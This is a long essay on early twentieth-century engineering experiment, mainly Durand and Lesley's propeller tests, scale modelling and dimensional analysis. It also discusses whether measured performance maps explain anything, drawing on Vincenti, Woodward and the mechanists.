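The tube tests for the Britannia Bridge were only partly parameter variation. Robert Stephenson, the railway's chief engineer, needed a bridge to carry trains across the Menai Strait. As Vincenti told Invention & Technology, engineers of the time thought a suspension bridge too flexible for trains, and an arch would have obstructed the Navy's masts. Stephenson therefore proposed iron tubes and asked William Fairbairn and Eaton Hodgkinson to help work out how to build them.

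Fairbairn began by loading round, oval and rectangular tubes until they broke. He measured their performance as he varied their shape and dimensions, much as Durand later did with propellers. But the plates along the top of the tubes kept wrinkling under compression, and from then on the engineers chose their tests largely in response to the failures. Fairbairn then built a one-sixth scale model of the rectangular tube. He loaded it until a part failed, strengthened that part and loaded the model again, repeating this until it carried more than twice its first breaking load. This was closer to improving a prototype at small scale. Hodgkinson's experiments were more like parameter variation. He crushed tubes made from plates of different thicknesses and found that thin plates failed at much lower stresses than thick ones.

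The engineers benefited from not keeping to a plan. A series of tests planned at the start would have covered only the quantities they already thought important, and nobody had studied the buckling of thin plates. They learned about buckling because they watched how each tube failed as well as recording the load.

The Davis wing, another of Vincenti's case studies, is not an example of parameter variation. In 1937 the inventor David Davis offered Consolidated Aircraft a wing cross-section he had derived from his own formula. It performed remarkably well in the wind tunnel at the California Institute of Technology, and Consolidated used it on the B-24 bomber, of which American factories built more than 18,000. Davis could not give a sound reason why it worked. Engineers later suggested that the shape happened to keep the air flowing smoothly over more of the wing than usual, though the rougher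 surfaces of production aircraft probably lost much of the benefit.

Vincenti's definition is loose, as this case shows, because it covers varying the object "or" its conditions. The wind-tunnel engineers did vary the angle at which the wing met the air, so their test qualifies if the definition is read literally. But nobody had arrived at the shape by measuring a range of shapes, and the test left Consolidated with one good wing and no measurements of similar ones. Varying the object is more valuable to designers than varying its conditions. In 1933, NACA had published tests of 78 related wing sections whose thickness and curvature changed in regular steps. A designer who needed a thicker wing could use those results to estimate how much drag it would add.

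### Variation and selection

In the last chapter of his book, Vincenti proposed a general account of how engineering knowledge grows. He borrowed it from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who held that people gain any really new knowledge by "blind variation and selective retention", which means trying things and keeping what works. Vincenti told Invention & Technology that "blind" did not mean random. Engineers rule out many ideas before testing any, but they cannot foresee how the remaining ones will do. The mailing-list post *the blind man's knowing* repeats his comparison with a blind man who walks down an unfamiliar street with a purpose and learns from the taps of his cane.

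Engineers can select among designs without testing the finished product. Early French aircraft builders did little theoretical analysis, so they had to fly their designs to find out what worked. The Wright brothers ruled out many designs without flying them, using calculations and a small wind tunnel. Vincenti thought that selection becomes more reliable as such substitutes for direct trial become more accurate. He was less sure that the variations become less blind, because engineers who have solved the easier problems move on to harder ones.

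In this account, parameter variation serves as a substitute for direct trial. A designer with Durand's curves can reject dozens of propellers without carving any. The word "retention" fits less well, since it suggests keeping the successes and dropping the failures, but Durand published the poor results along with the good. He had to, because the best propeller for one aircraft can be a bad choice for another. The curves for hollow-faced blades were useful too, even though those blades were less efficient, because they showed how much efficiency a designer would lose by choosing a hollow face.

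Vincenti's account of variation and selection also fits the Davis wing, since Davis tried a shape, it did well in the wind tunnel, and Consolidated kept it. The account therefore cannot be used to distinguish parameter variation from similar practices. It may describe engineering as a whole. Vincenti suggested that it might be an "engineering method" comparable to the scientific method, but he left the question open.

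### Do Vincenti's categories leave room for methods?

Vincenti also sorted what engineers know into six categories: fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and "design instrumentalities" (knowledge of how to go about designing). Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, argue that this list has no proper place for methods, although engineers spend much of their training learning them. They see a method as centred on an explicit series of steps that one person can teach another. Theoretical tools are things a method may use, and practical considerations mostly concern what a design should be like. Design instrumentalities seem a better fit, but Vincenti said little about them beyond very general ways of thinking, and admitted to including them "more for the sake of balance"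 than for completeness.

Parameter variation is a method in this sense. The experimenter chooses the variables and their values, keeps the other conditions steady, measures, and sets out the results so that others can compare them. Stacey and colleagues distinguish methods that give the same answer whoever applies them from methods whose results depend on the user's skill, and parameter variation is the second kind. Weick learned it from the Stanford work on propellers and applied it to engine covers, so he must have learned more than propeller data.

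Vincenti could reply that he had not overlooked parameter variation. Alongside his six categories of engineering knowledge, he listed seven activities that produce it, including experimental research. He treated parameter variation as a way of getting knowledge and classed the results as quantitative data. The criticism of his categories still stands, though, because knowing how to run such tests is also engineering knowledge.

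It leaves his account of the method mostly intact, since a designer can choose a propeller from the curves without being able to produce them. But that designer may not be able to judge how far to trust the curves. Lesley found the drift in the bearing friction because he knew how the apparatus could go wrong. Someone with only the tables could read efficiencies to three decimal places without knowing how far carving flaws might have shifted them.

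## How much theory the propeller tests relied on

Durand's curves describe 3-foot models in slow winds, but designers used them for propellers two or three times as large on much faster aircraft. For this they needed a reason to think that a large propeller would behave like a small one of the same shape, and that reason came from physical theory.

The tests were theory-free only in the sense that Durand and Lesley had no theory accurate enough to design propellers with. They still used theory to choose which features of the blades to vary and to apply their results to full-size propellers.

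### Choosing what to vary

In blade-element theory, the width, cross-section and angle of each strip of the blade matter, and Durand varied all three. He used the same wood throughout, although he listed its density and stiffness among the things that might affect performance.

Durand used the theory to calculate one feature of the blades, the variable pitch of half of the 48 models. Following Drzewiecki's method, he gave each of these models the standard pitch at 13 inches from the centre, then set the pitch everywhere else so that, by calculation, every part of the blade would meet the air at 3 degrees. He could not use the theory to predict accurately how efficient such a blade would be, but it gave him a definite shape to compare with uniform pitch.

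The tunnel's 11-foot fan had blades laid out by the same method. The airspeed readings also relied on theory, since a Pitot tube measures pressure, and converting that to speed requires a law of fluid mechanics.

### Carrying the results to full size

Engineers use "similitude" to mean the conditions under which results from a model apply to a device of another size or speed. They usually find these conditions by dimensional analysis, which uses the units of the quantities involved to work out how one quantity can depend on the others.

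The analysis starts with a list of everything that might affect the thrust, T, of a propeller of a given shape. A short list has six quantities. The diameter D, the revolutions per second n and the airspeed V describe the propeller and its motion. The density ρ, the viscosity μ (the internal friction that makes air drag on a surface) and the speed of sound c are properties of the air. Unitless ratios, such as pitch to diameter, describe the blade's shape.

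The behavior of a propeller cannot depend on whether somebody measures it in feet or metres, so any consistent units will do. It is convenient to take them from the propeller itself. Let the unit of length be the diameter, D, and let the unit of time be the time of one turn, 1/n. Let the unit of mass be the mass of a cube of air one diameter along each side, ρD³. In these units the diameter, the speed of rotation and the density all equal 1, so they drop out of the problem. The remaining quantities become pure numbers:

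- The unit of speed is one diameter per turn, nD, so the airspeed becomes V/(nD), which is the advance ratio J.
- The unit of force is mass × length ÷ time², which here is ρD³ × D × n², or ρn²D⁴. The thrust becomes T/(ρn²D⁴).
- The unit of viscosity is mass ÷ (length × time), or ρnD², so the viscosity becomes μ/(ρnD²). Engineers turn this upside down and call ρnD²/μ a Reynolds number, Re.
- The speed of sound becomes c/(nD). Turning this upside down and multiplying by π gives the tip Mach number, M = πnD/c, which is the speed of the blade tips round their circle as a fraction of the speed of sound.

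The thrust in these units can depend only on the other numbers and the shape, so T/(ρn²D⁴) is some function f of them. In ordinary units:

T = ρn²D⁴ × f(J, blade shape, Re, M)

The factor ρn²D⁴ sets the size of the force, because pressure on a blade increases with air density and with the square of the blade's speed, which is proportional to nD, and acts over an area proportional to D². J sets the angle of the oncoming air, the Reynolds number measures the inertia of the moving air relative to its friction, and the tip Mach number indicates how much the blades compress the air. Engineers have to measure the function f or calculate it from a theory of the flow, because dimensional analysis does not supply it.

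If Re and M make little difference, f depends only on J for any one shape, and a single curve describes every propeller of that shape. Testing five values of each of the six quantities in every combination would take 15,625 tests for one shape, while testing five values of J takes only five. Durand could also run a model at whatever wind speed the fan supplied, on warm or cold days, and plot all the readings on the same curve.

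To show how the conversion works, the table compares Durand's 8-foot propeller, flying at 3,000 feet, with a 3-foot model of the same shape near sea level, at the same J.

| | 3-foot model | 8-foot propeller |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (miles per hour) | 40 | 72 |
| Turns per second | 29.6 | 20 |
| J | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Thrust (pounds) | 16.5 | 347 |
| Reynolds number, compared with the model's | 1 | about 4.5 |
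| Tip Mach number | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Thinner air multiplies the larger propeller's thrust by about 0.91, slower rotation by 0.46, and greater diameter by 51, so it pulls about 21 times as hard as the model. The calculation assumes that the differences in the last two rows don't matter.

The derivation does not describe how air moves around a blade. The same formula would hold for a flat paddle or for a propeller that wasted nine tenths of its power. But the list of quantities has to be complete, and making it takes some knowledge of physics. The list for a ship would include gravity, because a hull makes waves on the surface of the water, but the list for an air propeller can leave gravity out. If an engineer forgets a quantity that matters, the algebra still produces a formula, and the error shows only when that quantity changes. Developers who carry training settings from a small AI model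 to a large one depend on a similar judgement about which quantities matter.

### Why no small model is an exact copy

Durand's own analysis, which used a method published by the physicist Edgar Buckingham, started from a longer list of fifteen quantities and conditions, including the finish of the blades, the density and stiffness of the wood, and turbulence in the air. Durand assumed that the model and the full-size propeller had the same shape and finish and worked in similar air. This reduced the list to five dimensionless ratios, all of which, strictly, had to match between the model and the full-size propeller. Two of the ratios concerned the bending of the blades.

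He then showed that they could not all match unless the two propellers were the same size. J, Re and M alone are enough to cause the conflict. In the same air, the model's tips must move as fast as the full-size propeller's to match its tip Mach number, but faster, in inverse proportion to the model's size, to match its Reynolds number. To match the Reynolds number of the 8-foot propeller, a 3-foot model would need a wind of 192 miles per hour and a tip speed of about 1,340 feet per second, which is faster than sound.

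The same problem affects model testing generally. The philosopher Susan Sterrett explains in *Scale Modeling* that a model with forces in exactly the right proportions usually has to be full size, because the requirements outnumber the quantities a modeller is free to choose. Modellers therefore match the ratios that matter most for the behavior they are studying and try to keep the resulting errors small. They may build several models of one object for different purposes. Models of large rivers are usually too deep for their length, because at true scale the water would be so shallow that the bed would affect the flow far too much.

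William Froude had dealt with a similar conflict when he tested model ships in a tank at Torquay. A small hull can make waves in the right proportion or have friction in the right proportion, but not both in ordinary water. He used the model to find the wave resistance and calculated the friction separately, from coefficients based on other tests.

Durand dropped the ratios he could not match. He ignored viscosity because he thought the air around a propeller was so turbulent that friction would have little effect. Matching the other ratios still required the same airspeed in the tunnel as in flight, so he also ignored compression of the air and bending of the blades, which experiments suggested were usually unimportant. This left only J and the propeller's shape. But he advised testing at the speeds of full-size propellers where possible.

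A model propeller could not have both exactly the same shape as the original and an equally smooth surface. An exact miniature has smaller surface bumps than the original, so it is smoother. Durand concluded that the justification for his law had to come from "actual experience rather than … abstract reasoning".

His copies of No. 7 at four sizes gave only some of that experience. At the same wind speed and the same J, the tips of all four propellers move at the same speed, so comparing them could reveal an effect of viscosity, over a 1.6 to 1 range of Reynolds numbers, but no effect of compression.

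### The comparison with flight

In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926), Durand and Lesley compared five birch propellers with models a little over a third of their size. Lesley directed the flights, made on a Vought VE-7 biplane at NACA's Langley laboratory from May to August 1924. Durand directed the model tests at Stanford. Each model propeller ran in front of a model of the aircraft's wings and forward fuselage, because an aircraft slows the air reaching its propeller.

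Lesley had no instrument that could measure thrust in flight, so he calculated it from the aircraft's weight. The pilot first made a series of glides with the propeller turning just fast enough to produce almost no thrust. In a steady glide, the drag equals the part of the weight that acts along the sloping path, so Lesley could calculate the drag from the weight and the slope. The pilot then flew at full throttle at speeds from 50 to 135 miles per hour, climbing, flying level or diving as the speed required. In a climb, the propeller has to overcome both the drag and the part of the weight that acts along the path, so Lesley added the two to get the thrust. In a dive, that part of the weight helps pull the aircraft forward, so he subtracted it from the drag.

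The slope was measured with a streamlined case that the aircraft trailed on a cable. A mercury tube inside registered the case's tilt. The slope was uncertain by about half a degree, which could make the thrust wrong by 17 pounds, or as much as 4 per cent. Lesley took the engine's power from a calibration on the ground. A second calibration after the flights showed that the engine had lost about 3.5 per cent of its power, so he assumed a gradual decline from one flight to the next.

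The full-size propellers absorbed 6 to 10 per cent more power than the models predicted and produced 6 to 10 per cent more thrust, with both differences averaging about 8 per cent. Efficiency depends on the ratio of thrust to power, so the two errors largely cancelled, and the model and full-size efficiencies generally agreed to within 3 per cent.

Durand and Lesley thought the difference too large and too consistent to be an accident of measurement, and suggested that viscosity might explain it. The full-size blades were 2.7 times as large as the model blades and moved about three times as fast, so their Reynolds numbers were about eight times as high. A formula then used to correct wing data gave an increase in lift of about the right size. But the tip Mach number had also risen, and the full-size propellers often met the air at an angle because the aircraft flew with its nose up. The comparison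 could not separate these causes. Some later model tests gave slightly more thrust, and Durand and Lesley acknowledged that better measurements might remove much of the disagreement.

### The comparison with airfoil theory

For their other check, in Report 196, Durand and Lesley compared the 80 models with blade-element theory, which they called airfoil theory. They described each blade by its cross-sections at five distances from the centre. Many propellers shared the same sections, so 48 model wings were enough for all 80. One of the calculations they printed in full, for a blade like No. 3's at J = 0.5, gave an efficiency of 0.663, against a measured 0.675. Most predictions were less accurate. Only 48 of the 300 predicted efficiencies in the normal working range came within one percentage point of the measured value, and only 44 of the predicted powers came within 2 per cent.

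The test wings had about the same proportions as the narrow blades, while the wide blades were shorter relative to their width, which may help explain why the theory's errors differed between the two types of blade. Other errors came from the wing tests. At low speeds, the air flowing over the thicker wings could switch between two patterns, abruptly changing the lift and drag. The laboratory measured lift and drag at different times, so it sometimes measured the lift under one pattern and the drag under the other. This unsteadiness tended to disappear as the speed increased, and the test wings ran at much lower Reynolds numbers than the propeller blades.

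So the theory depended on scale models too, because it needed measured lift and drag for each section, and those measurements had their own problems of similitude. Durand and Lesley were comparing a prediction built up from tests on parts of a propeller with a test of the whole propeller.

The average error of this theory, 7.6 per cent in power, is almost the same as the average difference between models and flight, 8 per cent. The model tests were still much more useful to a designer, because the five full-size propellers all differed from their models in the same direction and by similar amounts. A designer could add about 8 per cent to the power and be nearly right. The theory's errors followed no such pattern. However, the flight tests covered only five propellers, on one aircraft with one engine, while the theory was applied to 80.

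### Munk's use of the same data

Max Munk used the Stanford results to investigate how a propeller physically acts on the air and whether the usual account of this was sound. His *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* relates slipstream speed to tip speed with straight lines. The slipstream speed is a "nominal" one, calculated from the measured thrust using momentum theory.

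The lines make sense if the blades act as wings. Pitch affects the position of a propeller's line because a propeller with more pitch begins to pull at a lower tip speed. Width affects the slope because, once the propeller is pulling, a wider blade has more surface to push the air and adds more to the slipstream for each increase in tip speed. A designer could read the thrust at each J from Durand's curves, and Munk could relate that thrust to the blade's pitch and width.

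He still needed the tests to find the slope and position of each line, and he did not give a way to calculate them for a completely new kind of blade. He used his theory to organize measurements that Durand and Lesley had already made.

### The dispute over "theory-free"

One objection to calling the tests theory-free is that dimensional analysis is itself a physical theory. Sterrett's account of scale modelling supports this objection. She describes the theory of dimensions as the basis of the method and stresses that similarity between a model and its target is an objective matter of equal ratios. The theory determines how to build the model and convert its measurements. *Models of machines and models of phenomena* (Sterrett 2004) lists general scientific principles, the laws of particular sciences and practical experience among the knowledge behind such models.

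Sterrett also points out that the method requires less information than solving an equation for the flow, because the modeller doesn't need to have the equation. This is an important concession to the other side of the dispute, because it means a person can know exactly how to convert a propeller's thrust from one size to another without being able to calculate it at any size.

Those who defend the phrase "without an underlying theory" can argue that when a theory cannot predict performance, engineers must rely on measurement for the essential work. Tomar (2026), in *Engineering Theories Within Carnapian Received View*, makes a related argument that engineers in general can make progress with empirical laws alone. He takes the term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who distinguished empirical laws from theoretical ones. An empirical law connects things that people can measure fairly directly,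 such as the temperature of a metal rod and its length. A theoretical law explains the empirical one, in this case through the behavior of atoms. Tomar's main examples come from hydraulics, where engineers used measured coefficients to calculate the flow of water out of openings, though no theory could account for the coefficients.

Durand's curves fit this description. He knew from dimensional analysis that efficiency would depend on J and the shape of the blade, but not that a hollow driving face would lower it. All his comparisons between blades came from tunnel tests. Yet Tomar's category of empirical law is an incomplete account of the curves, because generalizing from readings on 3-foot models to propellers of every size requires a reason to ignore size.

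The two sides disagree mostly about wording, since each can accept the other's account of what Durand did, but the wording can matter in practice. Readers who take "without theory" literally may think careful measurement is enough and skip listing the quantities that could matter. If they are told instead that the method rests on physical theory, they may trust the formula more than Durand did. He used the theory to decide which conditions ought to match, then used tests to find out whether he could ignore the ones that didn't.

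Vincenti's own research shows that theory can help even when its prediction fails. In the supersonic wing tests of 1946 to 1948, Vincenti and his colleagues measured the drag of two triangular wings. Each had a ridge where it was thickest, 20 per cent of the way back on one wing and 50 per cent on the other. A new theory by Allen Puckett, which left out friction, predicted that moving the ridge forward would reduce the drag, but the wing with the forward ridge had more drag.

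They suspected friction, which is lower where the air next to the wing flows smoothly than where it is turbulent. To find out where each kind of flow occurred, they adapted a British evaporation technique. They coated the wings with a mixture of mainly glycerin and ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes, until the parts under turbulent air had dried. Then they dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the surface was still wet. Smooth flow covered about three quarters of the wing with the ridge at the middle, but only about a quarter of the other.

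Puckett's theory helped explain the difference. It gave the pressure at each point on the wings, and engineers already knew that air tends to become turbulent where the pressure rises along its path. On the wing with the forward ridge, the calculated pressure rose over a larger area, and the glycerin had dried in roughly the places where the pressure rose. The drag measurements had shown which of the two wings was better. With the calculated pressures as well, the engineers could see that shaping any wing this way to reduce pressure drag might increase its friction drag.

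## Whether a table of measured results explains anything

A designer who had only Durand's curves could choose a good propeller, but it is less clear whether the designer understood why it was good. That depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation was dominant for much of the twentieth century, held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature and the circumstances, showing that it was to be expected. The curves fail this test because readings from 48 pine models are not a law of nature. They do better on James Woodward's later account, which he based on the controlled experiment.

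### Explanation as answers to what-if questions

Woodward set out his account in *Making Things Happen* (2003). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his central idea is that the possibility of intervention is essential to causation and explanation. On this view, to explain an outcome is to say how it would have differed if the things it depends on had been different. Such a statement is called a counterfactual. Woodward (1997) wrote that an explanation places the outcome "within a space of alternative possibilities".

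The counterfactuals have to be about interventions. An intervention changes one variable so that any effect on the outcome comes through that variable. Suppose an airfield's records show that aircraft with high-pitch propellers burn less fuel per mile. The saving may come from better engines, because the owners of the newest aircraft bought those propellers. The airfield could use the records to predict how much fuel the next aircraft with a high-pitch propeller will burn, but not what would happen if a mechanic put such a propeller on an old aircraft. Durand's carvers changed the pitch and kept the other listed features the same, so his results do help predict the effect of changing the propeller.

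Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, gave such explanations a general form:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Therefore Y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

Y is the outcome, the Xs are the variables it depends on, and g is the rule that connects them. For a narrow, tapering, flat-faced propeller of uniform pitch, X₁ could be the pitch ratio, 0.7, and X₂ the advance ratio J, 0.75. Y is then the efficiency, and g is the Stanford performance map, which gives an efficiency of 0.740.

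The map g explains a propeller's efficiency, Y, only if the values of the input variables, the Xs, are at least approximately true of that propeller and g remains correct under at least some interventions that would change Y. For a pitch ratio of 0.9, g gives an efficiency of 0.796. The propeller's pitch ratio of 0.7 rather than 0.9 therefore explains why its efficiency is 0.740 rather than 0.796.

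The rule g need not be a law. Hitchcock and Woodward's own example is a formula for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + error

A gardener could fit this to measurements without knowing how plants grow. Hitchcock and Woodward count it as explanatory, though "only minimally so". Durand's map is much the same kind of thing, with a table in place of the formula. The case for saying that it explains something can therefore be set out as an argument:

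1. To explain an outcome, it is enough to say correctly how it would have differed under interventions on the things it depends on.
2. A person with Durand's map can do this for a propeller's efficiency.
3. So a person with the map can explain a propeller's efficiency.

### Whether the map's answers are correct

The second premise is easier to check. Apart from one adjustable model, nobody at Stanford changed the pitch of a propeller and tested it again. Durand compared No. 7 with No. 3, which were separate pieces of wood, but the counterfactual is about a single propeller. He had to assume that the wood in No. 7 would have performed like No. 3 if carved to No. 3's shape. Drug trials need a similar assumption, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it.

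Two of the copies of No. 7 had peak efficiencies about two and a half points below the original's, which indicates how far this assumption can be trusted. At J = 0.85, raising the pitch ratio from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the measured efficiency from 0.605 to 0.810, a change far too large to be explained by differences in carving. At J = 0.65, the same change in pitch ratio lowers the efficiency from 0.777 to 0.760. This drop is smaller than the gap between the copies and the original, so the map could be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

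The gaps between the tested settings are another problem. Hitchcock and Woodward require an explanatory rule to hold for all small changes around the actual values. To show why, they alter Galileo's law of falling bodies so that it gives the right falling time from a few chosen heights and the wrong time from the heights in between. They compare the result to a broken watch, which is right twice a day. A table with entries for pitch ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has no entries between those values, so the user has to interpolate.

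Interpolation can be badly wrong if the settings are far apart. Suppose Durand had never tested a pitch ratio of 0.7, and a designer estimated its efficiency at J = 0.65 by averaging the results for 0.5 and 0.9. The estimate would be 0.660, against a measured 0.777. The real table has closer settings, but estimates between them are still uncertain. For a pitch ratio of 0.8 at the same J, a straight line between the two nearest results gives 0.769, and a parabola through the results for 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives 0.798. Durand tested only two blade widths, so a designer had no third result against which to check a straight line.

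How a change is made can also matter. In Hitchcock and Woodward's plant example, pouring a season's water on the plant on the last day will not have the same effect as spreading the same amount over weekly waterings. They solve this by replacing the total with a separate variable for each week. Pitch ratio has a similar defect. Turning the blades of Lesley's adjustable model raised the pitch by different amounts along their length, so it may not have the same effect as carving blades for a higher pitch. A designer who asks what more pitch would do therefore has to specify how the pitch varies along the blade.

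These problems limit the second premise without defeating it. The map gives correct answers about large differences between settings at or near those tested.

### Two engineers

Suppose two engineers advise aircraft builders by post. The first has only Durand's curves. The second has a theory of the flow, better than any that existed in 1926, and uses it to calculate each propeller's performance from the shape of its blades and the properties of the air. As long as the builders ask about propellers within the tested range, both engineers send the same figures, and the builders cannot tell from the letters which engineer has the theory.

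Most people would probably say that the second engineer understands propellers better. On Woodward's account she does, because she can answer questions that the builders have not yet asked. The first engineer cannot say how a propeller with three blades or thicker blades would perform, because all of Durand's models had two blades and he did not test thickness separately. The second engineer can calculate both, and can also work out how fast the blade tips can go before the figures stop being reliable.

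Suppose a builder then complains that a propeller's efficiency is five points below the figure in both letters. The first engineer can say only that the propeller must differ from Durand's models in some way the table leaves out. The second can calculate how much efficiency a thicker blade or a bent tip would lose, and see which comes closest to five points. The owner of an AI-built system who has only its test scores may be in a position similar to the first engineer's.

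The example can also test the first premise. Suppose the second engineer's theory is false and fits Durand's results only because its inventor adjusted it to fit them. Her letters about two-bladed propellers are still correct, and she can still describe how the air supposedly moves over the blades. But her answers about three-bladed propellers are wrong, and she doesn't know it. It would be odd to say that she understands propellers better than the first engineer, who at least knows that he has no answer. A story about causes adds to understanding only if it is true enough to give correct answers to further questions, as we would expect if the first premise is right.

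### Knowing that efficiency changes and knowing why

The map shows only that efficiency changes with pitch. That is enough for a designer to explain why this propeller's efficiency is 0.740, but not why efficiency depends on pitch in the way it does.

Galileo's law has the same limitation. Near the Earth's surface, an object dropped from a height of h metres falls for t seconds, where

h = 4.9t²

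A stone dropped from 20 metres takes 2.0 seconds to land. The law explains why it takes 2.0 seconds rather than 1.4, which is the time from 10 metres, but it does not explain the figure of 4.9. For that one needs Newton's theory, which gives

h = (GM/2R²)t²

Here G is the gravitational constant, and M and R are the planet's mass and radius. On Mars the figure is about 1.9 instead of 4.9, and the stone takes about 3.3 seconds. A theory of the flow would likewise show how Durand's propeller curves depend on things he kept constant.

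### Explanatory depth

Hitchcock and Woodward think Newton's explanation is deeper than Galileo's because it correctly answers more what-if questions about the falling stone. Their view is based on invariance, and Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalization invariant if it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees, so explanations can differ in depth.

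Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one explanation can be deeper than another, such as being more accurate or holding over a wider range. Perhaps the most fundamental, in their view, is to turn a background condition into a variable, as Newton did with the planet's mass and radius. Merely stating the condition doesn't deepen the explanation. Adding "near the Earth's surface" to Galileo's law rules out some exceptions, but the law still doesn't predict how objects fall on Mars. Similarly, heading Durand's tables "for two-bladed wooden models in a slow wind" would make them safer to use but no better at explaining.

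Covering more subjects does not deepen an explanation either. Durand's report bound together with a table of steel strengths would apply to more things, but it would explain a propeller's efficiency no better than the report alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a different view of depth, Weslake's, on which an explanation can be deeper than a more detailed one if it would also apply to other possible systems, including physically impossible ones. On that view, the lack of detail about the air might count in the map's favor, since the same map would be correct in a world where some other process produced the same figures. This seems implausible for propellers, because the map omits things that a propeller's efficiency depends on.

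A deeper explanation may also be less accurate. Blade-element theory answers more questions than the map because it covers blades that nobody has tested, but it was less accurate for the blades that Durand did test. Hitchcock and Woodward expect such conflicts, and think that formulas fitted to measurements in biology and the social sciences are often more accurate within their range than deeper theories.

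### Looking up an answer without understanding it

Someone can also copy a figure from the map and understand almost nothing. Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, describes a homeowner who learns from a fire marshal that his house burned down because old 9-volt batteries sparked and set fire to their box. He understands how it happened and how tape over the terminals would have prevented it. He tells his young daughter only that old batteries caught fire. She knows the cause but could not say what would have prevented the fire.

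A clerk who finds 0.796 in the right row and column is in the daughter's position. The philosopher Alison Hills, whom Sullivan quotes, thinks that understanding why something is so takes more than a correct belief about the reason. She thinks you also need to have the relationship between the reason and the result "under your control", which includes being able to explain it, handle similar cases and draw the right conclusions.

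A designer who has worked with the curves can do these things. She knows that raising the pitch ratio from 0.7 to 0.9 helps only when J is above about 0.68. She also knows that a larger diameter lowers J, so a larger propeller may need less pitch. The clerk could have worked this out from the same table and the definition of J, but he hasn't. Hills's point therefore counts against the clerk's claim to understand, but not against the designer's. It applies to theories too, since a clerk could type a blade's dimensions into a program based on the second engineer's theory and copy out the answer with just as little understanding.

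Philosophers disagree about whether this ability is anything more than knowledge. Paulina Sliwa argues that the homeowner understands the fire better than his daughter because he knows more about it. Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities, but thinks they are the kind people use to acquire ordinary knowledge, unlike a potter's skill at the wheel. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, disagrees, judging knowledge by how a person arrived at a belief but understanding by what the person has achieved. By that standard, the clerk can gain knowledge by copying a figure from a reliable table without understanding much. The dispute affects how to teach the clerk, who might need only more facts or might also need practice in using them. The designer has both the facts and the practice, so she understands on either view.

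### The demand for a mechanism

The mechanists, who are the hardest opponents to answer, reject the first premise. They think that explaining an outcome means describing the parts of a system and how they work together to produce it. A randomized trial can show that a drug helps patients recover without showing how it works. Carl Craver applied a stricter standard to Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, in which channels in the cell's membrane open and close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered the model only a "mechanism sketch" because it left out the molecular details of how the channels do this. By that standard Durand's map is not even a sketch, since it leaves out everything that happened along the blade. The missing detail can matter in practice. An engineer who knows that the outer part of a blade meets the air at too steep an angle knows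 where to recarve it, while one who knows only that the propeller has lost five points has to experiment.

Woodward's account can accommodate much of this. The angle at which each part of the blade meets the air is a variable, and so is the lift on that part, so a description of the mechanism lets us answer further questions about what would happen if either changed. Hitchcock and Woodward agree that filling in the steps between a cause and its effect improves an explanation. The remaining dispute is whether an account without those steps explains anything.

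Here the mechanists' position is weaker, because every description of a mechanism has to stop somewhere. Even blade-element theory relies on tables of measured lift and drag. Craver and David Kaplan have tried to define when an explanation has enough detail, and a mechanist could reply that measured lift and drag are an acceptable place to stop. But then measured results can be part of an explanation even when nobody has explained them. A doctor who says that a patient recovered because of a drug has also given a true and useful reason, even if nobody knows how the drug works. The mechanists are right that an engineer should want more than a table of measured results, but they have not shown that such a table explains nothing.

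The map therefore gives real but limited understanding. A competent user can explain why a propeller has one efficiency rather than another if the difference comes from a feature or operating condition that Durand varied, and if both settings are at or close to ones he tested. The difference also has to be larger than the two or three points that separated supposedly identical copies, and everything he kept constant has to stay the same. The user cannot explain why efficiency depends on those features as it does, or say what would happen if something Durand kept constant changed.

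## Why measured results fail outside the cases tested

A performance map can be accurate for every model Durand tested and still mislead the designer of the next propeller. The new aircraft may change something he held constant, or combine features he never tested together. A design can also differ so much from earlier ones that its success depends on a kind of behavior earlier designers could ignore. By 1940 American engineers had met all three problems, with propellers, engine covers and a suspension bridge.

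### An omitted variable: tip speed

Durand's curves plot efficiency against J, which does not fix how fast the blades move. A blade tip moves round its circle at πnD, and J is V/(nD), so

tip speed = πV/J

At a given J, the tip speed depends only on the airspeed, not on the propeller's size. In a wind of 40 miles per hour (17.9 metres per second) at J = 0.7, a model's tips move at π × 17.9/0.7, or about 80 metres per second. On an aircraft flying at 150 miles per hour (67.1 metres per second) at the same J, they move at about 301 metres per second. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second near sea level, so the model's tips reach 24 per cent of the speed of sound and the full-size propeller's reach 88 per cent. The Stanford map gives the same efficiency for both, 0.780 for model No. 3.

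Biermann and Hartman (1938), in *The Effect of Compressibility on Eight Full-Scale Propellers Operating in the Take-Off*, explained why the difference matters. Air speeds up as it passes over a blade, so it can reach the speed of sound while the blade is moving more slowly. A shock wave then forms, and air passing through it slows abruptly. Much of the air's energy of motion turns into heat, which increases the drag, and the pressure behind the shock rises, which reduces the lift. These effects begin at lower speeds on a thick blade section, or on one that meets the air at a steep angle, sometimes at only 40 or 50 per cent of the speed of sound.

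Engineers saw signs of this loss in flight before they had measured it thoroughly. Crowley and Mixson (1928), in *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight*, reported tests on a VE-7 biplane, the type Lesley had used. None of their propellers exceeded 71 per cent efficiency, at least 4 or 5 points below what model tests suggested. One was a duplicate of a propeller Durand had tested at Stanford as a 3-foot model. It gave about the same thrust as the model but absorbed more power. Crowley and Mixson thought high tip speed was probably the main cause, because a British curve of efficiency against tip speed showed a loss of about the right size. But the British results also showed a small change in thrust, which Crowley and Mixson had not found and could not explain.

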